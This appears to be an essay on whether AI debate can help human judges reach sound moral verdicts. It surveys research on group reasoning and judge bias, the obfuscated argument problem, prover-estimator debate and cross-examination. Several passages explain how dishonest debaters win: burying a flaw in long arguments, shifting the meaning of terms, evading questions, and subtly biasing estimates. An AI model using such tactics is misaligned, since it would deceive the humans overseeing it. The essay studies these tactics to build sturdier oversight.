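When these conditions hold, one person who is right can win over a majority that is wrong, a pattern known as "truth wins". According to *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* (2022), the strength of the person's argument, not their confidence, predicts whether the majority gives way. The standard example is the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, cite one study in which about 9% of people solved it alone and 70% did in groups, though other studies found smaller gains. *The more the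 merrier* (2018) explains that when demonstrability is low, people who couldn't find the answer may not recognise it when someone else does.

Debate relies heavily on the third condition, which the judge of the prime-counting debate met. Moral questions as a whole usually fail the first condition, because a utilitarian and a Kantian don't share a system in which either could prove the other wrong. But parts of those questions can meet all four conditions. For example, a debater can show, nearly as conclusively as in arithmetic, whether a principle about kidney sales would also permit the sale of votes.

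### Does discussion improve moral judgment?

Evidence that ordinary discussion helps with moral questions would be encouraging for debate between AI systems. Mercier and Sperber believe that it does help, as Mercier had argued in 2011, but they acknowledge that this is hard to test without a clear moral benchmark. If we had one, they write, there would be no reason to argue.

Psychologists can avoid the problem of having no known answer by using questions that adults agree on and children don't. Jean Piaget told children about John, who opens a door and breaks six cups that he couldn't have known were behind it, and David, who breaks one cup while trying to get at some sweets. In a later study by Patrick Leman and Gerard Duveen, most nine-year-olds thought John was naughtier. When children who disagreed talked it over in pairs, they were five times more likely to settle on David than on John.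 This is good evidence that argument can improve a moral judgment, but only on a question that adults have already settled.

Studies of adults have to measure improvement in some other way. *Online dilemma discussions as a method of enhancing moral reasoning* (2022) tested such discussions with graduate students who worked in health and social care. The first group's scores on a test of moral reasoning didn't improve. The researchers then redesigned the course, and a second group's scores improved while the control groups' did not. The main score measures how far people appeal to broad principles instead of personal interests or existing rules, so a higher score is an improvement only if such appeals are better.

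Research on dilemmas about harming one person to help many is harder still to interpret. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, review several studies in which groups accepted the harm more readily than individuals did. But *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* (2022), which studied people in what its subtitle calls an interdependent culture, found the opposite. The share of judgments favouring the greater overall benefit was 52.9% when people answered by intuition, 43.7% after they deliberated and 37.0% after they talked in groups. A utilitarian would say that discussion improved judgments in the studies reviewed in the 2025 paper and worsened them in this one, and a strict opponent of sacrificing people would say the reverse.

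It might seem better to look at why the verdicts moved. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* used a statistical model to separate the causes and found that human groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals but cared just as much about moral norms. Keshmirian and colleagues had copies of the same AI model discuss dilemmas in groups of two or three. All six models became more accepting of direct harm for the greater good, but apparently for other reasons. Some gave less weight to norms, and others became more impartial between strangers and people close to them. Someone who cares about the quality of reasoning might approve of one of these changes and not another, even though the verdicts moved the same way.

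### Four measures that need no agreed answer

Experimenters therefore need measures that don't depend on which way opinions should move. They could plant an invalid step in an argument and see whether the judge notices. For example, they might write, "Causing needless suffering is wrong. This farm causes none. So this farm does nothing wrong." The conclusion doesn't follow, because the farm might be cheating its workers. If debate helps, judges should catch more of these steps without rejecting more of the unaltered arguments.

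Discussion doesn't always help people spot invalid arguments. Massolo and colleagues gave Argentinian students eight short arguments about facts and asked whether each conclusion followed. Groups did better than individuals on valid arguments. But on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, individuals averaged 1.22 correct answers out of two and groups only 0.99, about what guessing would give. A second study found a smaller difference in the same direction, which was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that everyone in a group may look for a way to make a believable conclusion work, and that a group is more likely to find one. A debate should be less prone to this because one side is rewarded for looking for the flaw. Even so, a good score for catching planted errors could mislead. Planted errors tend to be textbook errors, while a debater trained to win would look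 for ones that judges miss. Judges could also catch every invalid step and still be poor at weighing values.

Judges should also give the same verdict when something irrelevant changes, as in the résumé test. Besides names, experimenters can vary the wording of a question or the order of the speeches. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied debates on subjective questions, where they could not compute how often the AI judge was right. Before the debates, they reworded 300 questions and discarded those on which any of their four debater models changed its answer, which left 145. This gave them stable opinions, but it may also have removed many of the hardest questions.

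It isn't always obvious which influences on a verdict are irrelevant. Troop and Lagnado asked people to act as jurors in the trial of senior sailors who had killed an apprentice to save their own lives. Of the 102 people who judged only this case, 72 voted to convict, compared with 90 of the 98 who had just judged a similar case. The difference could be an arbitrary effect of order, or the earlier case may have made people realise that the sailors could have drawn lots, which is a reasonable ground for judging them more harshly. To test the second explanation, the researchers replaced the earlier case with a prosecutor's remark about the lottery. Then 75 of 100 voted to convict, not significantly more than without the remark. So the researchers could not say whether the earlier case had swayed the jurors arbitrarily or taught them something, and a debate that changes people's minds will often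 raise the same doubt. A dogmatist would also pass every test for irrelevant influences, so passing doesn't show that a verdict is right.

A third measure is whether judges who began on opposite sides end up agreeing. Because they started far apart, their agreement seems to deserve more credit than a single judge's opinion settling over time, but people can agree for poor reasons. Troop and Lagnado also put 85 students into 15 small groups to discuss the apprentice case and agree on a verdict. When the students then voted individually, 74 kept to their group's verdict. But some groups had agreed on guilty and others on not guilty, and the overall share voting guilty was 72%, the same as among 29 students who had judged the case alone.

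Some of those students may have been persuaded, while others may have wanted to look consistent. According to *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups* (2025), people tend to shift their moral views towards what they think the majority believes. Keeping the judges apart would remove that pressure, although the same misleading argument could still fool both.

Disagreement can mislead too. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret and using contraception. Participants gave an average of nine reasons why this was wrong. The experimenter rebutted every one, but most participants kept their judgment. Mercier and Sperber argue that this can be rational, because people can have good intuitions that they struggle to put into words, and someone who loses an argument may reasonably suspect that an expert would have won it.

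The last measure compares the verdict after a short debate with the verdict of people who have had much longer to reflect. Irving and Askell suggested a similar comparison for identifying good judges. This measure is also the closest an experiment can come to their version of reflective equilibrium. For example, one panel might spend a month on the kidney question, with access to a library and specialists, while other judges hear a twenty-minute debate. If debate works as a shortcut, the judges who hear it should agree with the panel more often than people who simply answer the question.

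More time doesn't guarantee better conclusions, though. Mercier and Sperber's example is Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that all men are created equal but owned nearly two hundred slaves. He used his brilliant mind and huge library to assemble political, physical and moral reasons against immediate emancipation. They think that people who reason alone mostly find justifications for what they already wanted, and do better when others challenge them. The panel should therefore include people who disagree. But then its month of deliberation would be a long debate, and a match with the shorter debate's verdict might only mean that the same rhetoric persuades people over thirty days as well as over twenty minutes.

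### An invented example

An experiment can measure belief bias on a value question by independently varying whether an argument is sound and whether the judge likes its conclusion.

Suppose a transplant hospital's charter lets the hospital arrange for donors to recover their losses but forbids anyone to pay for the organ itself. Judges have to decide only whether the charter allows a particular payment, so the charter is the standard for whether an argument's values are correct. In one case, a donor asks for three weeks' lost wages. The sound argument concludes that the charter allows this, which will annoy people who want no money involved in transplants. In another, a patient offers a stranger $50,000 for a kidney. The sound argument concludes that the charter forbids this, which will annoy people who favour a market in organs. The judges first state their own views on paying donors. Then,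 for each case, they read a sound argument and an unsound one for the opposite conclusion, and pick the better one. If the judges saw only one of these cases, one political side might seem better at reasoning only because it liked the right answer.

Suppose judges who read the arguments without a debate pick the sound one 80% of the time when they like its conclusion and 45% of the time when they don't. In a simple model, judges pick the conclusion they like in a share b of cases, regardless of the arguments, and otherwise find the sound argument with probability a. Then b + (1 − b)a = 0.80 and (1 − b)a = 0.45. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives b = 0.35, which makes a about 0.69, so in this model judges decide about a third of cases by liking alone.

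Debate should shrink that gap, but a smaller gap isn't enough to show that debate has worked. The table compares three hypothetical results with the starting point.

| Result | Sound argument picked when judges like its conclusion | Sound argument picked when they dislike it | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debate | 80% | 45% | 35 points | 62.5% |
| Debate reduces the bias | 82% | 74% | 8 points | 78% |
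| Debate confuses everyone | 52% | 50% | 2 points | 51% |
| Debate helps but leaves the bias | 95% | 60% | 35 points | 77.5% |

Experimenters need both the gap and the average. The debate that confuses everyone would rank best on the gap alone, and the average is almost the same for a debate that removes most of the bias as for one that removes none of it. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (2021) describes a scoring method that experimenters can also use to separate bias from plain error in individual judges. The method counts a wrong answer as biased only if the same person correctly answers a matching problem in which logic and belief agree.

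The charter makes the example workable, but it is also the main limitation. Judges can score perfectly by applying unjust rules, and a judge who thinks the charter is wrong may have good reason to dislike what follows from it.

The numbers above are invented, but people do judge bad arguments less harshly when they support their own side. In *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024) asked 1,325 Finns to rate 50 fallacious arguments, mixed with 20 strong ones, on euthanasia, cannabis, immigration, nuclear power and genetically modified food. They told participants to be objective and consider only how well each claim was justified. On a scale from 1 to 5, fallacies that supported a participant's own view averaged 2.63, and fallacies against it averaged 1.98. The study involved no debates and its analysis covered only the weak arguments, so it can't show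 how often people would choose a sound argument over an unsound one.

The results are of some use in choosing judges. Participants who were more open-minded, reasoned better about science and relied less on intuition were better at spotting fallacies, especially those that favoured their own side. But these traits explained only 7.4% of the variation in ratings on average, compared with 21% for people's attitudes to the topic. Picking thoughtful judges would probably narrow the gap but leave much of it for debate to close.

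## Where does a debate about a moral question end?

A factual debate usually ends with a small claim that the judge can check. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, describe how the cat-and-dog game might go if the judge could inspect only one pixel of the photo. One debater says that a brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear, and the other says that it is a collar on a white cat. They make more and more specific claims until they disagree about whether a certain pixel is white or brown. The judge then settles the debate by looking at that pixel.

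A debate about a hidden text can end with a quotation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dispute over a large change to a program that ends with the question of which version of a software library is in use. In each case, the judge can settle the last point without trusting either debater, and any two judges who checked would agree.

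A debate can also end when one side contradicts itself, in ethics as easily as in any other subject. But if both sides stay consistent, a moral debate tends to narrow to a moral claim that neither side can break down any further. A well-known puzzle about population shows how.

### A debate about adding people

The philosopher Derek Parfit presented the mere addition paradox in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The paradox arises from comparing populations by their size and by how well people's lives go. On the scale used here, a life at 0 is neither worth living nor worth avoiding, and a life at 100 is wonderful.

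| Population | People and welfare | Total welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | The same 1 million at 100, plus 1 million others at 40 | 140 million | 70 |
| B | 2 million at 75 | 150 million | 75 |

Suppose Alice argues that B is better than A, and Bob argues that A is better. Alice says that A+ is no worse than A, because the only difference is a million extra people who are glad to be alive. She says that B is better than A+, because it has a higher total and average, and no inequality. She concludes that B is better than A.

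If Bob concedes because 75 is still a very good life, Alice can repeat the argument from B. She adds 2 million people at 30, then levels everyone to just over 56, and the levelling again raises both total and average welfare. Each round doubles the population and cuts each person's welfare by a quarter. After sixteen rounds, there are about 65.5 billion people at a welfare of 1. Their lives are barely worth living, but their total welfare is more than 650 times that of A. Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that such a population would be better.

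Alice's sums are right, so Bob has to attack a premise. He could say that A+ is worse than A because the average falls from 100 to 70. This blocks the argument at its first step, as the encyclopedia article *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) points out, but it has other implications that are hard to accept. Suppose we add to A 100,000 people so miserable that their welfare is −100. The average falls only to about 82. If we judge by the average, adding 100,000 people in torment is better than adding a million people who are glad to be alive.

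Bob could instead say that A+ is neither better than A, nor worse, nor equally good. Alice's conclusion then no longer follows, because something can be better than A+ without being better than A. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) closes this gap by making the original people better off as well. In Huemer's version of A+, the original million rise from 100 to 101, and 99 million new people have lives at 1. Everyone in either population would have a selfish reason to prefer A+. Huemer then levels all 100 million people to 3, which raises total and average welfare, and reaches the Repugnant Conclusion in one round.

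Bob might next challenge the comparison of A+ with B. B is better on total welfare, average welfare and equality, according to notes for an ethics course at Pomona College (2021). Bob can answer that these measures leave something out, because the best lives may contain things that no quantity of lesser pleasures can replace. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), Parfit was still trying to defend a view of this kind. A drawback, according to other notes from Pomona College, is that the theory now has to judge whose pleasures are better. Alice will also ask Bob in which of the sixteen rounds the irreplaceable things disappear.

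That leaves transitivity, the principle that if B is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then B is better than A. Huemer lists four philosophers who have denied it. The usual objection is that anyone who denies it could lose all their money through a series of trades. Suppose Bob thinks that A+ is better than A, B is better than A+, and A is better than B. He would pay a small amount each time to swap A for A+, A+ for B, and B for A, which is what he started with. Some philosophers reply that it isn't always rational to choose the better of two options.

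Each line of attack ends with the judge asking whether a comparison seems right. The judge can't check the answer directly, as they could check a pixel in a debate about an image. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* lists eight ways of dealing with the problem, including accepting the conclusion and accepting that no theory of population ethics will be satisfactory. Rocché adds in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction* that philosophers don't even agree on what would count as a solution.

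Facts can still help. Huemer argues that people misjudge the final population partly because they can't imagine large numbers. Psychologists could test whether people's judgments change when a population grows from a billion to a trillion, and Alice could show the judge the results. But a judge who learns that their intuition is insensitive to numbers still has to decide how far to discount it. Huemer gives five criteria for when to revise an intuition, such as whether it conflicts with other firm intuitions, and says that none is decisive.

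The rules of debate make this harder, because a debate follows one line of argument. Bob will attack whichever premise this judge trusts least, and the verdict will depend on that premise alone. A judge who finds every premise convincing will have to rule for Alice, even if they are surer that the conclusion is false than that all the premises are true. Huemer grants that people sometimes know an argument is wrong without being able to find the flaw. One can reasonably reject Zeno's clever arguments that nothing moves, for example, without knowing where they go wrong. But Bob can't win a debate just by insisting that there must be a mistake somewhere.

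### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI ran into this difficulty on questions that did have known answers. *Writeup* describes the debates they held between people on tricky physics problems, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted human judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates were unreliable even with very smart judges who spent about an hour on them, because dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from their weak points. The team therefore made debaters narrow the dispute to one claim in each round, and added cross-examination to stop them from changing their account of what they had meant.

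In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters still had a way to win. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with so many plausible steps that the honest debater knew it was wrong but couldn't say where. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes that are extremely hard to find. The honest debater says that the number has smaller prime factors, and cites a quick test that shows this without finding them. The dishonest debater picks some number X and says that there are no such factors below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without doing part of the work of factoring the number. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest debater splits the chosen range in two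 and says that neither part contains a factor. The dishonest debater can also say that a step in the honest debater's proof is wrong, but that they can't tell which one.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to make debate fail in practice, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that testing a number is much easier than factoring it. They found their physics arguments harder to tell apart. The honest arguments were also long. Two of them had around 30 steps each when less than half written out.

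They also gave a method from formal logic for defending a false claim F. The debater chooses a statement S that nobody in the debate can settle, then claims that S is true and that if S is true, so is F. Exactly one of these two claims is false. If S is true, the conditional is false because F is false. If S is false, the first claim is false, and logicians count the conditional as true. The debater can defend each claim in the same way, so that one claim in four is false, then one in eight, and so on.

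Small doubts about each step of a long argument can add up to a large doubt about the whole. If an argument has twenty independent steps and each is 97% likely to be right, the probability that all of them are right is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. A judge who checks any one step will almost always find nothing wrong, even though the argument has about a 46% chance of containing an error. To be 90% sure that every step is right, the judge would need to be about 99.5% sure of each, and few people could say whether their confidence in a moral premise is 97% or 99.5%.

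Alice's sixteen rounds use 32 comparisons between populations, which aren't independent because every round relies on the same two principles. If a principle that holds in the first round holds in all of them, there are only three premises to doubt, including transitivity. If each premise is 97% likely to be right, the whole chain has a 91% chance of being right. With 32 independent comparisons, each 97% likely to be right, the chance would be only 38%. Bob will say that the principles hold for good lives but fail at some point as the lives get worse. So the debaters also disagree about how many separate premises the argument depends on, and therefore how likely it is to be right.

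In the physics debates, the honest debater had another way of knowing that the conclusion was false, but Bob mainly has his sense that the conclusion is repugnant. That sense might be good evidence or belief bias, and the judge can't easily tell which. Barnes and Christiano note that experts can often be justifiably confident of things they couldn't prove step by step to a layperson, because their confidence comes partly from experience. If moral insight is sometimes like this, a debater who has it could lose to a glib opponent.

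A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post raised a different difficulty, arguing that the most heated disagreements are between worldviews in which each belief supports the others. For example, an atheist asks what made God, and a Christian replies that God was never made. Such opponents can't go through each other's proofs and agree on each step. Another commenter replied that everybody's arguments rest on unproven assumptions. In a debate between such worldviews, the judge may see clearly which step is disputed, but will probably settle it according to their own worldview.

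### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

The comparison with PSPACE in the original 2018 paper assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the flaw. One way to help more limited debaters is to make them write out the whole argument, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version people can judge may be far too long for an AI system to produce. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead changed what the opponent has to do. In their prover-estimator debate, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

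1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob estimates how likely it is to be right.
2. Alice breaks the claim into a few subclaims that together support it.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, including how their truth is connected.
4. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a human judge can decide directly.

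Alice earns points when Bob's estimate for a claim doesn't fit his estimates for its parts and she predicted the direction of the error. In the last round, she earns points if the human judgment differs from his estimate in the direction she predicted.

Suppose Alice's argument has twenty steps, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that each step is 95% likely to be true and that the argument as a whole fails. Alice then has to find a flaw in his estimates. If she picks a step and says his estimate is too low, she is probably right, but she earns very little because the estimate was only five percentage points off. Under the original rules, Bob would have lost because he couldn't find the false step.

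The main theorem has two parts. An honest Alice can always secure a certain minimum reward if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, a condition explained below. If Alice often lies, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward below that minimum. This strategy needs only moderately more computing power than Alice's, as long as each round has few subclaims. Together, the two parts imply that ideally trained debaters would answer almost all questions correctly if honest, stable arguments were available.

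The guarantee covers averages over many questions, so individual verdicts can still be wrong. The proof shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The procedure in the proof can't be run in practice because it needs the right answers, so real training would have to find the strategy another way.

### Are moral arguments stable?

An argument is stable if small errors in its subclaims have only a small effect on its conclusion. More exactly, it has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of coming out wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of coming out wrong. A lower ρ means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adopted this definition in a July 2026 revision that corrected an error in their main theorem.

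In their example, 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. The majority would disappear if 100 of those 400 were wrong, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%, even if the studies tend to go wrong together. But in an argument with twenty steps that must all be right, ρ is 20, and a 1% chance of error in each step could add up to a 20% chance of a wrong conclusion. The number of debates needed for useful training grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is on the order of 64 debates for the drug question and 8,000 for the twenty-step argument.

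Some moral arguments resemble the research on the drug. A case for banning cars from a city centre might cite cleaner air, quieter streets, fewer accidents and safer routes to school, and it could still hold if one or two of these points turned out to be wrong. But an argument that something is morally permissible often has to rule out every serious objection. Someone who defends a kidney sale may need to show that the seller understood the risks, that nobody threatened them, that the broker didn't lie, and so on. If there are ten such conditions and the failure of any one would make the sale wrong, ρ is 10.

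Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future methods might have a computer check mathematical proofs and use debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. The argument for the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't fit neatly into either category. A computer could confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but it couldn't check the premises, which are uncertain judgments.

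When only an unstable argument is available, the protocol rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this safe because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. In ethics, this would probably favor the views people already hold, since a surprising conclusion usually needs a longer argument than a familiar one, and the protocol is stricter with long arguments. Huemer could reply that he offers four separate lines of argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. If any one of them would be enough, a flaw in one does little damage to his case, unless they share a mistaken assumption.

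Beth Barnes, who helped identify the obfuscated argument problem, discussed the new method in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). She was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think people should change their minds much about how serious the problem was. A judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting all long arguments, but the difficulty had always been to tell the honest ones from the dishonest ones.

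The protocol also treats the human judgment in the last round as correct, so if the last subclaim is that adding happy people never makes the world worse, Bob will do best by predicting what the judge thinks about it. In the same discussion, Irving acknowledged that systematic human bias could make the method unsafe, however well the training worked.

### When the judge's patience runs out

Kovařík and Carey studied how a debate's length affects its result. In their simplest model, each debater reveals one true fact per round, and an ideal judge updates perfectly on what they reveal. A debate of N rounds always reaches the truth if the answer depends on N facts or fewer, because one honest debater can reveal them all. If the answer depends on even one more fact, the result can be as wrong as possible.

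They describe three kinds of question that cause trouble, and all three also arise in moral debates. Some questions are unfair to one side. To prove that a policy wrongs nobody, for example, an honest debater may have to discuss everyone it affects, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. Other questions invite distractions. A dishonest debater raises a problem that takes the honest one a whole turn to explain away, then raises another, until time runs out.

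The last kind is unstable in a different sense from the one above, because any new fact can reverse the answer. Suppose someone lied to a stranger, which seems wrong. Then we learn that the stranger was looking for a person to kill, so the lie seems right. Then we learn that the stranger was an undercover police officer and the liar knew it, so the lie seems wrong again. A judge who expects that one more fact could always reverse the verdict may stay at 50% however much they hear. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the winning answer is then "50%", even though the truth is a definite yes or no and both debaters know it.

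Debate works better when the evidence is a set of independent points for and against, as it roughly is when someone is choosing a car. If the debaters make their strongest points first, the judge can stop once the losing side couldn't catch up even if all its remaining points were as strong as its last one. Moral considerations often overlap, though. A judge who hears that poor people feel pressure to sell their kidneys, and also that many sellers regret it, may count the same harm twice.

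Kovařík and Carey also suggest a warning sign that experimenters can check without knowing the right answer. If changing who speaks last makes a large difference to the result, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. Experimenters could easily run this test on moral questions.

### Is "we don't know" a good enough ending?

Wei Dai (2019), in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, describes philosophy as a debate that may never end. A proof settles a mathematical question, perhaps after a round or two in which people find and fix mistakes. In philosophy, somebody can always make a new argument, and it may be impossible to say in advance how many rounds a question will need.

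Dai compares philosophy to a computer that can revise its answer any number of times. It may eventually settle on the right answer and never change it again, but someone looking at the screen cannot tell whether that has already happened. If moral philosophy is like this, a debate of fixed length can give only the answer reached by the time it stops. The comparison is a conjecture, and the long history of disagreement in philosophy would also make sense if some of its questions had no answers. One commenter on Dai's essay argued that philosophy is good at dividing large questions into parts that a science can answer, but bad at answering them itself.

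The debaters could admit that they don't know, as Irving and colleagues intended them to when a question is too hard. But Kovařík and Carey's model shows that such an admission, in their case an answer of 50%, can win even when the debaters know the truth, because they don't have time to show it. A judge who sees "I don't know" win can't tell whether nobody knows the answer or the debate was too short.

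It is also hard to establish that a moral question is open. Suppose Alice says nobody knows whether B is better than A. Bob can quote Huemer, who calls the Repugnant Conclusion one of the few "genuine, nontrivial theorems of ethics". He could also quote Knutsson (2024), who rejects the common view that population ethics is exceptionally difficult and thinks largely correct answers are already in print. To defend her answer, Alice has to persuade the judge that these philosophers are overconfident, which means returning to the arguments she hoped to leave undecided.

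Alice could give a more useful answer by stating what the question depends on. She could say that B is better than A if adding happy people never makes the world worse, if raising total and average welfare while removing inequality always makes it better, and if "better than" is transitive. She could then describe the unwelcome consequences of rejecting each premise. Bob could attack this answer by finding a missing premise, an error in the logic or an unwelcome consequence she left out. The judge could check most of those objections without deciding which population is better.

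This would let the debate end on something closer to a pixel, but it would answer a narrower question than the user asked. Alice could still mislead by describing some drawbacks more vividly than others. A government deciding whether to encourage larger families would still have to choose which premise to give up, or accept the conclusion.

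## What can cross-examination find that an exchange of speeches misses?

Even if Alice states every premise, she can change what the premises mean during the debate. In the debate about population ethics, she relied on the claim that adding happy people never makes the world worse. If "happy" describes people who enjoy their lives, many judges would agree, but the claim doesn't apply to billions of lives that are barely worth living. If "happy" describes anyone whose life is even barely worth living, the claim does apply, but fewer judges would accept it. So Alice has an incentive to use the first meaning when Bob attacks the premise and the second when she draws her conclusion.

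Barnes and colleagues saw the same trick in their physics debates at OpenAI. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air trapped inside it. The ice alone does displace more water once the air has gone, but the water spills only if ice and air together displace more than before, and they don't. The dishonest debater could claim to mean the ice alone when the honest one denied that the displacement had increased, then include the air again when the honest one denied that the water would spill.

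An honest debater could ask which meaning the opponent intended, but in free-form debates a dishonest debater could pretend not to understand the question or answer it with another question. The honest debater could also explain that the meaning that supported one half of the argument undermined the other half. This sometimes worked, but it used much of the 250 characters allowed for an argument, and judges found it hard to follow. Judges could not simply rule against anyone who was vague, because honest debaters also had no room to define every term.

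### Questioning an earlier copy

The team's remedy was to let each debater question an earlier copy of the other. Under the 2020 rules:

1. Instead of making an argument, a debater may pick something the opponent wrote earlier and ask about it in up to 200 characters.
2. A copy of the opponent, in the state it was in just after writing that text, answers in up to 200 characters.
3. The debater may ask the question several times, for example ten, and choose which answer to use.
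4. The question and the chosen answer go into the transcript that the human judge reads.

The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debater will attack next, so it can't pick the meaning that best survives the attack. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater could ask whether "displacement" covers the ice alone. If the copy says yes, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If the copy says it includes the air, the honest debater points out that the air escapes instead of sinking. Bob could likewise ask a copy of Alice whether "happy" includes a life at a welfare of 1.

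Asking the same question repeatedly makes vagueness risky. Suppose a dishonest debater's copies say "ice alone" 70% of the time and "ice and air" 30% of the time. The chance that ten answers all agree is 0.7¹⁰ + 0.3¹⁰, or about 3%, so the honest debater will almost always have a contradiction to show the judge. But dishonest debaters can use the same rule. If an honest debater's copies misspeak 5% of the time, the chance of at least one slip in ten answers is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the opponent can show the judge that slip and leave out the other answers.

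Moral questions increase this risk because an honest debater may be torn between answers. One commenter on the writeup worried about questions so obscure that even honest partners would answer them differently.

In the complexity-theory model, cross-examination extends the problems debate can resolve from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially longer than the question. The argument assumes that each debater knows how copies of the other would answer, which is plausible for two copies of one model but not for two people.

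Since nobody can copy a person, the team devised substitutes for human debates. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can rewind the debate to the text in question. The opponent then commits to an answer, and they replay the debate from there. In another, which the team had not tested, each debater has a partner who waits outside. The partner returns, sees the debate only up to the disputed text, and answers the same question. If the opposing side can tell the two answers apart, the debater loses, because they probably tailored their answer to what came later in the debate.

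Barnes and colleagues thought a very evasive debater might still defeat the method. For example, a copy of the debater could reply that a claim is badly framed and so neither true nor false. The honest debater can then quote this reply if the opponent later relies on the claim. Using the reply this way seems fair in physics, but in ethics "it depends" is often the honest answer, and a judge who treats it as evasion will punish careful debaters.

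### The surgeon and the promise

Suppose a charity promised to build a concert hall with money a donor left it, but now wants to spend the money on malaria nets. Alice argues that it may, because the nets would do more good and only consequences matter. Bob asks a copy of Alice, taken just after she wrote this, whether a surgeon should kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others if nobody would ever find out.

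These three claims can't all be true:

1. An act is right whenever it has the best consequences.
2. Killing the patient would have the best consequences.
3. Killing the patient would be wrong.

The copy can accept the killing, which means giving up the third claim. Or it can qualify the first, perhaps by saying we should pursue the best consequences only in ways that don't kill anyone. It might try to deny the second by arguing that people would stop trusting hospitals, but Bob has already specified that nobody would find out.

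In an exchange of speeches, Alice could put off this choice. If Bob raised the surgeon, she could say she meant to compare only acts that violate nobody's rights. If he then argued that the donor had a right to the concert hall, she could go back to saying that only consequences matter. The copy has to choose a version of the principle before it knows that the donor's rights are coming next, so it can't tell which version will help.

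The human judge learns that Alice must give up one of the three claims, but not which one. Most people are more certain that the killing is wrong than they are of any general principle, so they would reject the first claim. A committed utilitarian might instead distrust the horror we feel at the killing and reject the third, which is just as consistent logically. Alice's choice may not settle the original question either, because a principle that forbids only killing still lets the charity break its promise. Bob would then have to ask why killing is an exception and promise-breaking isn't, and he and Alice would be back in an ordinary moral argument.

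Alice could also accept the killing and give the same answer in every similar case. Then, if her position is mistaken, no contradiction will reveal it. Bob has still made her state an implication that her speech left out and that many judges would find repellent, but treating it as a sign of error relies on the judge's moral sense.

Language models tend to give more mixed answers than Alice. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), seven of eight models would throw the lever in the standard trolley problem, but the models also gave weight to personal force and intention. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) used more than 600 trolley scenarios and found that advanced models appealed more to duties in balanced scenarios and more to consequences in imbalanced ones. This shift could be a contradiction or a sensible view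 that consequences matter more when one side has far more to lose. To tell which, an examiner would need to ask the model what its principle was.

It can also be hard to say what counts as a contradiction in ethics. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave three fairly small open models several versions of the same moral scenarios and translated the answers into formal logic. In one scenario, someone lies to their dying mother, who has dementia, about her husband's death. When the prompts stressed duties, 78% of the pairs of answers about this lie conflicted. But the measure was loose. In one pair counted as conflicting, the model first said that the morality of the lie depended on motives and consequences, then that it depended on weighing honesty against harm. Many people would accept both statements, and neither answer gave a clear verdict on the lie.

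A debater can also mislead while telling the truth. Barnes and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often divided a problem misleadingly and then made claims that were individually true. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, studied a related problem in a mathematical model of debate with cross-examination. At each step, one debater estimates a probability, and the other can call on the judge if the estimate is too far off. The first debater can bias every estimate slightly and still win. Over many rounds, these biases can convey a lot of information about something the judge never set out to decide.

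In the invented transplant case, for example, a debater could argue correctly that the hospital's charter forbids a payment and illustrate every point with a true story about an exploited seller. The judge would reach the right verdict about the charter, but might also become more willing to ban all organ sales.

### Cross-examining models about facts

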